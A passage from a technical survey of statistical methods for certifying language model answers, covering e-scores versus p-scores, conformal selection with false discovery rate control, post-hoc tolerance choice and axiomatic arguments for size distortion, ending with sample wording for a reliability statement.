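With $\beta = 0.02$ and tolerances down to 0.01, this is 3. Small tolerances therefore need very accurate labels. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, a 2026 work on noisy labels, describes how to correct a rank-based threshold if the labels are wrong at random and the noise rate is known or can be estimated. This correction does not help when particular kinds of answers fool the labeller.

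### Evidence from real use

In their magazine article, Dhillon, Pandeva and Curth write that users naturally revise their tolerance after inspecting the answers. This is plausible, but neither the article nor the original paper reports a study of how people choose tolerances, or any use of e-scores in a working product. In the experiments, a program chose every tolerance that was set afterwards. It is unknown how close real users' choices come to the worst case, and therefore how much protection they lose with p-scores. It is also unknown whether users understand what a tolerance of 0.05 means when they have chosen it afterwards. No independent replication seems to have appeared by November 2026.

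## 2022 to 2026: accepting many answers at once with a limit chosen afterwards

Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts and gets 950 wrong. A filter with a tolerance of 0.05 may let a wrong answer through on 5% of all prompts, or 50. If it also keeps all 50 right answers, half of the answers the user sees are wrong. E-scores have the same weakness, because expected size distortion also averages over all prompts, including those where the user keeps nothing.

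Statisticians who test many hypotheses at once usually limit the share of errors among the accepted items instead. The average of this share is the false discovery rate:

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{number of wrong answers accepted}}{\max(1,\ \text{number of answers accepted})}\right] .$$

In the example the share is 0.5, ten times the tolerance. Kotte's criterion, which limits the average error among the answers given, is similar to the false discovery rate, but the false discovery rate counts a batch with no accepted answers as free of errors. This difference matters if the model is very bad at the task. If every answer is wrong, a false discovery rate of 0.05 means only that the user accepts nothing in 95% of batches, and all the answers she accepts in the other 5% are wrong.

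### Conformal selection

In 2023 Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès showed how to limit the false discovery rate with conformal p-values, a method now known as conformal selection. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, applied it to the outputs of language models. They train a predictor of correctness on some of the outputs labelled right or wrong and keep the rest for calibration. The p-value of a new output is the p-score for a response with a single answer, so it is low if the predictor rates few wrong calibration outputs at least as highly as the new one.

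The next step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method from 1995. For a batch of $m$ outputs and a level $\alpha$, it finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$, and accepts the $k$ outputs with the smallest p-values. As a rough justification for this threshold, an output is wrong and has a p-value of at most $t$ with probability at most $t$, so a batch contains at most $mt$ such outputs on average. If the user accepts $k$ outputs, the wrong share should then be about $mt/k$ or less, which equals $\alpha$ when $t = \alpha k/m$. To accept 50 of 1,000 answers at a level of 0.05, the user needs p-values of at most 0.0025 and should expect at most about 2.5 wrong answers among the 50. A full proof must also account for $k$ depending on the p-values. Gui and colleagues give one that assumes a form of exchangeability and no ties.

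They tested the method on batches of 500 trivia questions with two older open models from Meta, Llama 2 and OPT. An answer counted as right if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. The predictor used the model's own confidence and the agreement among 20 answers to the same question. At a level of 0.05, the method accepted up to half of the right answers from Llama 2, which was wrong at most a quarter of the time. It accepted almost nothing from OPT, which was wrong about half the time. A simpler rule, which accepted an answer if the model gave it a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ of being right, exceeded the permitted error share and also found fewer of the right answers.

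A few hundred labelled questions were enough for good results, and more labels mainly made them steadier. The same was true of a second test on chest X-ray reports, although the method found a smaller share of the good reports there. A report counted as good if, according to an automatic labeller, it agreed with a radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 findings. Gui and colleagues caution that the labeller's output can differ from human evaluation, so the guarantee applies to that output and not to a doctor's judgement.

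The user has to fix $\alpha$ in advance, as with the earlier filters. If a level of 0.05 yields three answers and she needs thirty, she can't raise the level without losing the guarantee. With a batch of one, the procedure accepts the answer when its p-value is at most $\alpha$, so choosing $\alpha$ afterwards breaks the guarantee exactly as it does with p-scores.

### The same procedure with e-values

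Wang and Ramdas replaced the p-values with e-values. Their procedure accepts the $k$ largest e-values, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th largest e-value is at least $m/(\alpha k)$. This is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure applied to the reciprocals of the e-values. A user who wants to see her options can turn the condition around and compute the smallest level at which she may accept $k$ answers:

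$$\alpha_k = \frac{m}{k\, E_{(k)}} ,$$

where $E_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest e-value.

Take ten answers whose largest e-values are 40, 25, 12 and 5, with the other six below 1.

| Answers accepted | Smallest e-value among them | Its e-score | Level for the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.083 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

Accepting a fifth answer would raise the level above 1. The best answer has an e-score of 0.025, but a user who picks it out of ten has to state a level ten times as high, 0.25. Accepting two answers allows a lower level than accepting one, because the second e-value is more than half the first. With a fixed level of 0.25, the procedure accepts two answers, and with a fixed level of 0.1 it accepts none.

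The user may look at this table before she decides. Suppose she accepts $k$ answers and states a level $\alpha$ of at least $\alpha_k$. Every accepted answer then has an e-value $E_j$ of at least $m/(\alpha k)$, which means that $1/k \le \alpha E_j/m$. Each wrong answer that she accepts adds $1/k$ to the wrong share, so

$$\text{wrong share} = \sum_{\substack{j \text{ accepted}\\ \text{and wrong}}} \frac1k \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{m} \sum_{\substack{j \text{ accepted}\\ \text{and wrong}}} E_j \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{m} \sum_{j \text{ wrong}} E_j .$$

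Dividing by $\alpha$ gives

$$\frac{\text{wrong share}}{\alpha} \;\le\; \frac1m \sum_{j \text{ wrong}} E_j .$$

The right-hand side contains neither $k$ nor $\alpha$, so her choice doesn't affect it. Each of the $m$ terms has an expected value of at most 1 if right answers count as 0, so the expected ratio of the wrong share to the chosen level is at most 1. Wang and Ramdas used this argument for a fixed level, and Ramdas and Wang state it for a level chosen afterwards. With a batch of one, the result reduces to the bound on expected size distortion.

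The proof does not involve multiplying probabilities, so the e-values may depend on one another in any way. For p-values with unknown dependence, statisticians have to divide the level by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$, which is about 7.5 for 1,000 answers. This division is usually unnecessary for conformal p-values because sharing a calibration set makes them positively dependent, but it may be needed if the prompts in a batch are related in other ways.

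The proof also covers any selection of answers, not only the top $k$, if the user computes the level from the smallest e-value in the selection and the number of answers selected. In the example, if she discards the best answer and keeps the second and third, her level rises from 0.28 to $10/(2 \times 12) = 0.42$. Discarding an answer does not weaken a guarantee that counts errors per prompt, but here it can raise the share of wrong answers among those left. For the same reason, $m$ has to count every answer she scored. If she looks at the e-values, sets aside the five least promising answers and then uses $m = 5$ in the formula, she halves the stated level without justification.

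If a response has several partial answers, the user may first pick one for each prompt in any way. When the picked answer is wrong, its e-value is at most the largest among that prompt's wrong answers, and this maximum averages at most 1. Wang and Ramdas point out that errors in the e-values, such as those from faulty labels, change the limit on the expected ratio in proportion.

### Letting the user choose from the whole list

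Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, combined this procedure with the ratio e-value from 1998. Their post-hoc conformal selection has four steps:

1. Compute the ratio e-value of every candidate in the batch and sort the candidates.
2. For each $k$, compute the level $\alpha_k$ for the top $k$ candidates.
3. Choose the $k$ with the highest utility, where the utility is any function that rises with the size of the set and falls with the level.
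4. Report the chosen set and its level.

The utility might be the expected number of right answers, $k(1-\alpha_k)$. For the ten answers above, this is 0.75, 1.6, 2.2 and 2.0 for sets of one to four answers, so the method accepts three. A user who needs a minimum number of candidates can instead choose the set with the lowest level among those that are large enough.

Their e-values are closely related to e-scores. The raw score is the estimated odds that a candidate is good, raised to a power $\gamma$, and good calibration examples get a score of nearly 0. If $\gamma = 1$ and good examples scored exactly 0, the e-value would be the reciprocal of the e-score on the odds scale. A user who has computed e-scores for a batch of prompts can therefore apply the method directly to those scores.

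Zhu and Simeone ran their tests on synthetic data and three real datasets, and none of the tests involved a language model. The synthetic tests used 1,000 calibration examples and batches of 100. They split each real dataset at random 100 times. The tasks were to find students who would get a job (85 calibration examples and 85 candidates), molecules with a musky smell (about 660 of each) and unusual sensor readings from a space shuttle (14,500 of each).

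On the job and shuttle data, they first compared their method with three others that let the user choose the level afterwards. The simplest computes the level from p-values and ignores that the user chose it later. Its average ratio of wrong share to stated level was above 1. The second uses half of the calibration data to choose a level and the other half to apply it. It kept the ratio below 1, but had the lowest utility on the job data and often selected too few candidates on the shuttle data. The third, which builds on work by Gazin and colleagues, uses a bound that holds for all set sizes at once with 90% probability. It also kept the ratio below 1, but overstated the wrong share. With e-values, the average ratio was closest to 1, and the selected set was always large enough.

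On all the data sets, Zhu and Simeone compared the post-hoc method with ordinary conformal selection at a fixed level, which they set to the average level the post-hoc method had reported. They required the methods to select at least half of the candidates on the synthetic data and at least a tenth on the real data. The post-hoc method always met this requirement, but the fixed level fell short in a noticeable share of the runs. The post-hoc method also found more of the good candidates on average, but in some batches a larger share of its selections was wrong, especially with the molecules.

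This advantage comes from adjusting the size of the set to each batch, not from finding better candidates, since both methods rank candidates by the same prediction. P-values are the better choice for someone who is happy with a fixed level and a varying number of answers, because they accept everything that e-values accept for the same scores and level.

When the batch and the calibration set are both large, the wrong share in a single batch is unlikely to exceed the stated level by more than a small margin. This is because the right-hand side of the last inequality in the proof is at most the average of $m$ e-values, computed as if all the true outcomes were known, and Zhu and Simeone show that this average approaches 1 as the batch and the calibration set grow. Their result requires independent draws from one source and scores with a finite variance. In their simulation, the wrong share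 was slightly below the stated level on average, and the gap narrowed steadily as the number of examples of each kind grew from 100 to 5,000.

The required batch size depends on the scores. That simulation used a power of 3, but most of the tests on real data used a power of 50, which turns a 10% difference in odds into a 117-fold difference in scores. One or two calibration examples can then make up nearly the whole sum, and the average of the e-values may settle very slowly.

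The algorithm also has a small flaw. When the formula gives a level above 1, the algorithm reports 1, which can break the guarantee if the user accepts the set, as with e-scores above 1. Utilities that give no credit to a set with a level of 1 avoid the problem, as does accepting nothing when the formula gives more than 1.

### How large the e-values have to be

Accepting a few answers from a large batch requires very large e-values. The table shows what a user needs to accept part of a batch of 1,000 answers at a level of 0.05. The last column assumes plentiful calibration data and uses the Qwen model's average calibration value on math solutions, which is 1.39 on the odds scale.

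| Answers accepted | E-value needed | Calibration prompts, at least | Estimated probability of correctness needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 19 | 97% |
| 500 | 40 | 39 | 98.2% |
| 100 | 200 | 199 | 99.6% |
| 50 | 400 | 399 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 20,000 | 19,999 | 99.996% |

The third column gives the minimum number of prompts, which follows from the ratio's upper limit of $n+1$. Even with twice that many, an answer needs odds about twice as high as it would with unlimited data.

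Rank p-values need the same minimum amount of calibration data, but they only require an answer to score better than every wrong calibration answer. To get an e-value of 400, an answer must score 400 times as high as the average calibration value. In a batch like the one with 950 wrong answers, where only a twentieth of the answers are worth accepting, a user of e-values may well be unable to accept any answers at a level of 0.05.

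Wang and Ramdas offer a way to recover some of the lost power. At a fixed level, their procedure only checks whether the e-values reach the thresholds $m/\alpha$, $m/(2\alpha)$, $m/(3\alpha)$ and so on, so any excess above a threshold has no effect. If the user knows how the e-values of wrong answers are distributed, she can multiply all the e-values by a factor that makes use of this excess. For e-values of the form $0.5/\sqrt p$ and a level of 0.05, the factor is at least 6.3. But the factor depends on the level, so she must fix the level in advance. Zhu and Simeone leave finding a factor that works at every level to future research.

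### Choosing among model configurations

The items in a batch can also be configurations of one model. A developer may have twenty, with different prompts, temperatures or safety thresholds, and want to know which are reliable. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, treat this as a multiple testing problem. The hypothesis for each configuration is that its true error rate is above a tolerated limit, and the developer keeps the configurations for which she can reject that hypothesis. They contrast this with the usual practice of choosing the configuration with the best test result, which may be due to luck.

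Luck alone can easily make a configuration look much better than it is. Suppose all twenty configurations have a true error rate of 10% and the developer tests each on its own 100 prompts. There is about a 70% chance that at least one makes five errors or fewer, so that its measured error rate is at most half the true rate.

E-values suit this problem because a developer normally runs all the configurations on the same prompts, which makes the results depend on one another in ways that are hard to describe. The developer can build an e-value for each configuration by betting on successive prompts, as Kotte's test does. To test the hypothesis that the error rate is at least 10%, the developer starts with 1 and multiplies by $0.95/0.90$ for each right answer and by $0.05/0.10$ for each wrong one. If the prompts are independent draws and the hypothesis is true, the average of the product is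 at most 1.

A configuration with five errors in 100 prompts has an e-value of 5.3. If it is the best of twenty, the level for accepting it alone is $20/5.3 = 3.8$, so the developer has no reason to trust it. With 50 errors in 1,000 prompts, the e-value is about 18 million, and choosing among twenty configurations hardly matters. These e-values are products, so they can grow exponentially with the number of test prompts, whereas the ratio e-value of a single answer cannot exceed $n+1$. The loss of power is therefore a much smaller problem for configurations than for individual answers.

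After seeing the e-values, the developer can decide how many configurations to shortlist and state the corresponding level. She cannot change the tolerated error rate in the same way, because it is part of each hypothesis. If she changes it from 10% to 8% after seeing the results, she needs new e-values, and the guarantee does not cover her choice between the two rates unless she counts both sets of hypotheses in $m$.

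## 2026: what a bound on size distortion lets one claim about an answer

Suppose a user sees an answer with an e-score of 0.01, keeps it, and states a tolerance of 0.01. She could take this number to mean any of four things:

1. This answer has a 1% chance of being wrong.
2. At most 1% of the answers reported at 0.01 are wrong.
3. Over all prompts, errors are no more frequent than the average stated tolerance.
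4. If each error counts as one divided by the tolerance stated with it, the average count per prompt is at most 1.

Only the last claim follows from Dhillon and colleagues' theorem. The others can be badly wrong even when the expected size distortion is at most 1.

### The chance that one answer is wrong

The theorem limits only an average and holds even for a poor estimator, so a user can't work out from it how likely a particular answer is to be wrong. That likelihood also depends on how often the model is right, which does not appear in the guarantee.

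Even a perfect estimator doesn't generally turn the e-score into this probability. Suppose that each response is a single answer, that $\hat o$ is the true probability of correctness, and that calibration data are plentiful. On the odds scale, a calibration prompt contributes $\hat o/(1-\hat o)$ if its answer is wrong, which happens with probability $1-\hat o$, and 0 otherwise. The average contribution is therefore the average of $\hat o$, which is the model's overall share of right answers, $c$. An answer with an e-score of $s$ then has odds of $c/s$, so

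$$\mathbb{P}(\text{wrong}) = \frac{s}{s+c} .$$

For an e-score of 0.01, this is 1.1% if the model is right 90% of the time, 2% if it is right half the time, and 9.1% if it is right 10% of the time.

On the inverse scale, the same calculation gives an average contribution of 1, and the e-score equals $1-\hat o$. An e-score of 0.01 then means a 1% chance of being wrong, but only because the estimator is accurate, which the theorem does not assume. A user who trusted the estimator that much could use $1-\hat o$ without any calibration.

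Bayesian statistics can directly give the probability that an answer is wrong by updating a prior, a probability assigned before seeing the data. In their paper on admissibility, Chugg and colleagues show that a Bayesian can also let the data determine the loss from an error. If she always takes the action with the lowest expected loss after updating, no other rule has a lower average loss under her prior. But she gives up any error guarantee that holds without the prior. For a language model, she would need to know how often it is right on this kind of prompt and how its scores are distributed for right and wrong answers.

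### The share of wrong answers among those reported at 0.01

Suppose the e-value for a wrong answer is 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Its average is 1, so it is valid. If a model gets all of 10,000 prompts wrong, about 100 of its answers get an e-score of 0.01 and the rest get an infinite one. The user keeps those 100 answers and reports each at a tolerance of 0.01. All of them are wrong, yet the expected size distortion is $0.01 \times 100 = 1$, exactly the permitted limit.

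The ratio e-value can behave this way. Suppose 100 prompts that the model answers wrongly are shuffled, with 99 used for calibration and the last treated as new. If the estimator gives a positive value to only one of the 100 answers, the new answer has an e-score of $1/100$ if it is that one, and an infinite e-score otherwise.

The theorem does limit how many such errors occur among all prompts. An error at a stated tolerance of $a$ or less adds at least $1/a$ to a quantity that averages at most 1. Writing $\tilde\alpha$ for the stated tolerance, we get

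$$\mathbb{P}(\text{error and } \tilde\alpha \le a) \le a \quad \text{for every } a .$$

At most 1% of all prompts therefore end with an error at a tolerance of 0.01 or lower. To limit the share of wrong answers among those she reports at such tolerances, the user divides this 1% by the share of prompts on which she reports one. If she does so on half of her prompts, at most 2% of those reports are wrong. The limit rises to 5% if she does so on a fifth of them, and to 100% if she does so on only 1%, in which case she learns nothing. She can count these reports without knowing which answers are right.

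### Overall errors and the average stated tolerance

To compare the overall error rate with the average stated tolerance, let $D$ be $1/\tilde\alpha$ if the user makes an error and 0 otherwise. The e-score guarantee is $\mathbb{E}[D] \le 1$. Since $\tilde\alpha D$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise,

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{error}) = \mathbb{E}[\tilde\alpha D] = \mathbb{E}[\tilde\alpha]\,\mathbb{E}[D] + \mathrm{Cov}(\tilde\alpha, D) \le \mathbb{E}[\tilde\alpha] + \mathrm{Cov}(\tilde\alpha, D) .$$

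The covariance is positive if $D$ tends to be larger where the stated tolerance is higher. The error rate can then exceed the average tolerance, as it did for the user who stated 0.2 for hard objects and missed 40% of them. Gauthier and colleagues use a Taylor approximation that leaves out this covariance.

A weaker bound holds however the tolerance varies. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{error}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt{\tilde\alpha}\,\sqrt{D}\,\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\tilde\alpha]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[D]} \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\tilde\alpha]} .$$

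An average stated tolerance of 0.01 guarantees only that errors occur on at most 10% of prompts, and an average of 0.04 guarantees at most 20%.

No better general bound exists, because a user can reach this one. Suppose that all answers are wrong and that the e-value is 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. She keeps the answer and states a tolerance of 0.2 when the e-value is 5, and otherwise keeps nothing and states a tolerance of practically zero. She errs on 20% of prompts, and $D$ averages $0.2 \times 5 = 1$, which satisfies the theorem. Her average stated tolerance is $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, so her error rate equals the square root of that average and is five times the average itself.

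The square-root bound does not depend on how the raw scores are distributed, unlike the exact bound in the appendix of Gauthier and colleagues. Users can often get a tighter bound than either. A user whose tolerance never exceeds some ceiling errs on at most that share of prompts. If her highest tolerance is also at most twice her lowest, her error rate is at most twice her average tolerance. The simulated users in the experiments of Dhillon and colleagues were far from the worst case.

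### Errors weighted by the stated tolerance

The bound supports the claim that the expected value of the user's penalty $D$ is at most 1 point per prompt. An error at a tolerance of 0.01 carries a penalty of 100 points, and an error at 0.05 carries 20. She incurs at most one penalty per prompt. Over 1,000 prompts, her expected total is at most 1,000 points, which is equivalent to ten errors at 0.01, or fifty at 0.05, or five at 0.01 and twenty-five at 0.05.

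The penalty has a practical meaning if the tolerance reflects how much a mistake would cost. Suppose a user decides how to use an answer only after reading it. A mistake would cost her £20 in an internal note and £100 in an invoice. She uses the answer in the note only if its e-score is at most 1/20, and in the invoice only if it is at most 1/100. Her average loss from errors is then at most £1 per prompt. This is the rule that Grünwald's health officials followed, applied to single answers. If she can afford an average loss of £5, she may use thresholds five times as high.

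The average can take many prompts to settle. In the example where the e-value is 100 or 0, the penalty has a standard deviation of about 10, so the average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.3. If she calibrates only once, an unlucky calibration set can also make the average settle above 1.

Chugg and colleagues give four reasons for limiting expected loss instead of the probability of an error:

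- The statistician Abraham Wald already described hypothesis tests in terms of losses in 1939, and decision theory has used expected loss ever since.
- They know of no other theory that keeps significance levels and accept-or-reject decisions while letting people choose the level late.
- Researchers constantly misread error probabilities, and a different measure might avoid some of the confusion.
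- A limit on average loss makes it plain that any single study may be wrong.

They present these as a sketch, not a full defence. The argument about confusion is doubtful for e-scores because users see them on the same scale as error probabilities, so a score of 0.01 looks like a 1% risk.

### Three axioms that lead to size distortion

The weight of one divided by the tolerance could still be an arbitrary choice. Dhillon and colleagues took it from Koning's earlier work, and they remark that other measures of error exist but are not well understood. Koning (2026), in *Axioms for validity*, calls the existing arguments for size distortion heuristic and suspects that its connection to e-values was the main attraction. He then proves that it is the only criterion that satisfies three axioms:

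- **Only the reports matter.** Whether a procedure is valid depends only on how often it leads to each reported decision, such as "rejected at 0.01" or "not rejected".
- **Fixed levels keep their meaning.** If the level is always $a$, the procedure is valid exactly when it rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $a$.
- **Choosing by lot changes nothing.** If someone picks the level independently of the data, the result is valid if the test is valid at every level she might pick, and invalid if the test is invalid at every one of them.

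The proof is easiest to see with two levels, 0.01 and 0.05. Suppose the hypothesis is true, and let $x$ be the probability that a procedure rejects at 0.01 and $y$ the probability that it rejects at 0.05. Since only the reports matter, we can draw every procedure as a point $(x, y)$. A procedure on either axis rejects at only one level, so the rule for fixed levels applies. It is valid up to $x = 0.01$ on the horizontal axis and up to $y = 0.05$ on the vertical axis.

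If someone draws lots between two procedures, the result lies on the straight line between their points. Lines between valid points on the axes fill the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(0.01, 0)$ and $(0, 0.05)$, so everything in the triangle is valid. Any point beyond its sloping side lies on a line between an invalid point on one axis and an invalid point on the other, so it is invalid. A procedure is therefore valid exactly when

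$$\frac{x}{0.01} + \frac{y}{0.05} \le 1 ,$$

and the left side is the expected size distortion. The ratios come from the points where the triangle meets the axes, which the fixed levels determine. The sum comes from the straight edge between those points, which is due to the axiom about drawing lots.

For example, the researcher who states 1% when her p-value allows it and 5% otherwise has the point $(0.01, 0.04)$ and a sum of 1.8. She could have produced the same reports by choosing at random between two tests. With probability 5/9 she would run a test with a stated level of 1% and an actual error rate of 1.8%, and with probability 4/9 one with a stated level of 5% and an actual error rate of 9%. Anyone who accepts the axioms and rejects both tests must also reject her procedure.

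Koning also considers validity without significance levels. He replaces the axiom about fixed levels with one about small chances: if a procedure is invalid, a mixture that uses it often enough must be invalid too, whatever else is in the mixture. In his betting example, a bookmaker who refuses a sure loss of €100 must also refuse a bet that loses €100 except for a small enough chance of a gain, however large the gain is. Under this axiom and the other two, a procedure is valid exactly when the average of some non-negative loss is at most 1. So the case for averaging doesn't depend on significance levels, although the particular loss of $1/\alpha$ does. Someone who knows how much harm each kind of error does could base the loss on that instead.

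### The rival bound on the average tolerance

The expected-level bound instead requires that

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{error}) \le \mathbb{E}[\tilde\alpha] .$$

Gauthier and colleagues use this approach for prediction sets, where the probability of error should be at most the average reported level. Zhu and Simeone use the corresponding bound on the false discovery rate for batches. Both derive their bounds approximately from the bound on the average ratio. These bounds are appealing because they limit how often the user is wrong and agree with the ordinary guarantee when the tolerance is fixed.

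Koning objects that a researcher can meet the bound by stating higher tolerances in cases where she does not reject the hypothesis and so cannot make a false rejection. Suppose the hypothesis is true, and she rejects it at level 0.1 in 20% of cases. If she also states 0.1 in the other cases, her average level is 0.1, which is below her 20% rate of false rejections, so she fails the test. If she states 0.3 in the other cases, the average rises to 0.26 and she passes, although she has made exactly the same false claims.

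In the extreme case, she states 0.05 whenever she rejects and a level of 1 whenever she does not. If she rejects with probability $r$, the bound requires

$$r \le 0.05\,r + (1-r), \qquad \text{which means} \qquad r \le \frac{1}{1.95} \approx 0.513 .$$

She may therefore claim a result at the 5% level in 51% of the cases where the hypothesis is true. Her expected size distortion would be $0.513 \times 20$, or about 10. The bound is equally loose for a user who keeps every answer and states each answer's score as the tolerance. If all the answers are wrong, the scores only need to average at least 1, so scores of 0.05 for half of the answers and 2 for the other half would pass.

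This is a strong objection to using the expected-level bound as the definition of a valid method. But it doesn't show that the methods of Gauthier and colleagues or Zhu and Simeone allow such abuse, because those methods use e-values. With the prediction sets of Gauthier and colleagues, for example, errors at a tolerance of 0.05 or lower occur in at most 5% of cases, whatever tolerance the user states in the other cases.

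The dispute is about whether a tolerance should count when the user keeps nothing, which Koning acknowledges is a modelling choice. If it does count, a researcher who wants to reject as often as possible at 5% should state the most lenient level available whenever she does not reject, which he considers contrary to the spirit of classical testing. If it does not count, his axioms again leave only size distortion. His view seems right for a filter of model answers, since nobody relies on an empty output. But the user then has no direct measure of how often she is wrong.

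Statisticians proposed all three kinds of guarantee long before anyone used the name e-value. One requires that claims at each level be wrong no more often than stated. Koning's axioms rule out this requirement because it bans some overly cautious reports, and he traces it to Jack Kiefer's 1976 work on conditional confidence. The expected-level bound corresponds to an approach James Berger described in 1985, in which a procedure also reports an estimate of its own risk. Vovk proposed the bound on size distortion as an alternative in 1993, five years before he and his colleagues published the first conformal predictor.

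### The case for p-values under similar axioms

Koning's framework also covers p-values. He keeps the axioms about reports and fixed levels but replaces the one about drawing lots with two others. The first allows people to weaken a claim, for example by reporting a rejection at 4.7% as one at 5%. The second allows a researcher to run all the valid tests that rise and fall with the same underlying statistic and report the strongest result. Together, these axioms lead to the condition that defines a p-value.

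For model answers, this is the guarantee that at most 1% of all prompts end with an error at a tolerance of 0.01 or lower, at most 5% with an error at 0.05 or lower, and so on. P-scores provide this guarantee even if the user chooses her tolerance late, because an error at a tolerance of 0.01 or lower requires a wrong answer with a p-score of at most 0.01, which occurs on at most 1% of prompts. P-scores limit how often a penalty of a given size occurs, while e-scores also limit the average penalty. With p-scores, a user can make the maximum number of errors at 0.01 and still make many more at 0.05, whereas with e-scores the errors at all tolerances count toward a single limit.

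In the table, every answer is wrong. Each case meets a different combination of the three criteria.

| Stated tolerance | Errors | Average tolerance | Average penalty | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 if the p-value allows it, otherwise 0.05 | 5% | 4.96% | 1.8 | P-value condition |
| 0.2 for each error, otherwise nearly 0 | 20% | 4% | 1 | P-value condition, size distortion |
| 0.05 for each error, otherwise nearly 1 | 51.3% | 51.3% | 10.3 | Expected-level bound |

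The p-value condition differs from the bound on size distortion only in that it can be met by choosing at random among invalid tests. Koning gives an example with two invalid p-values. One is uniform over the numbers below 0.01 and above 0.51, so it is at most 0.01 with probability 2%. The other is uniform between 0.01 and 0.51, so it is at most 0.05 with probability 8%. A researcher who knows that both are invalid can still toss a fair coin and report the first on heads and the second on tails. The result is uniform between 0 and 1 and therefore valid. This can't happen with e-values, because an invalid e-value has an expected value above 1, and so does a random choice among invalid e-values. Koning proves that whenever a procedure meets the p-value condition but exceeds the bound on size distortion, someone could produce the same reports by choosing at random among invalid tests.

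The coin could also stand for the topic of a prompt. Suppose half of a user's prompts are about movies and half about artworks, and the lowest p-scores among the wrong answers follow Koning's two distributions. At a tolerance of 0.01, the filter errs on 2% of the movie prompts. At 0.05, it errs on 8% of the artwork prompts. Both rates exceed the tolerance, yet over all prompts the error rate equals the tolerance at every level. With e-scores, the expected size distortion can exceed 1 on one of the topics, but not on both.

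Whether this is a serious defect in p-values depends on what the user wants to know. If she cares only about errors below one tolerance, the p-value condition limits how often they occur, and it does not matter that the penalties at other tolerances add up to more than 1. If each tolerance stands for a real loss, the losses add up, and she needs the limit on the average. Koning describes the choice as one between principles and points out that other sets of axioms also lead to e-values.

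### Wording for a reliability statement

A developer who shows e-scores to users has to explain the penalty, because the guarantee is about its average. The statement should also name the source of the prompts and the people or programs that labelled the answers, since the word "wrong" has no other meaning in the guarantee. A sentence about errors at one particular tolerance helps readers who will never calculate a penalty. For an assistant that solves school math problems, with partial solutions as the possible answers, the wording could be:

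> We calibrated these scores on 1,000 problems, and two teachers checked the model's solutions. You may choose your tolerance after seeing the scores, as long as you keep only answers whose score is no higher than your tolerance. For each problem, the penalty is one divided by your tolerance if you keep anything the teachers would mark wrong (100 at 0.01, or 20 at 0.05), and zero otherwise. If your problems come from the same source as ours, the average penalty is at most 1 per problem, taken over problems and over the calibration samples we might have drawn. On the same average, at most 1 problem in 100 ends with an error at a tolerance of 0.01 or lower. A score of 0.01 does not mean that the answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, or that 99% of answers with this score are right.
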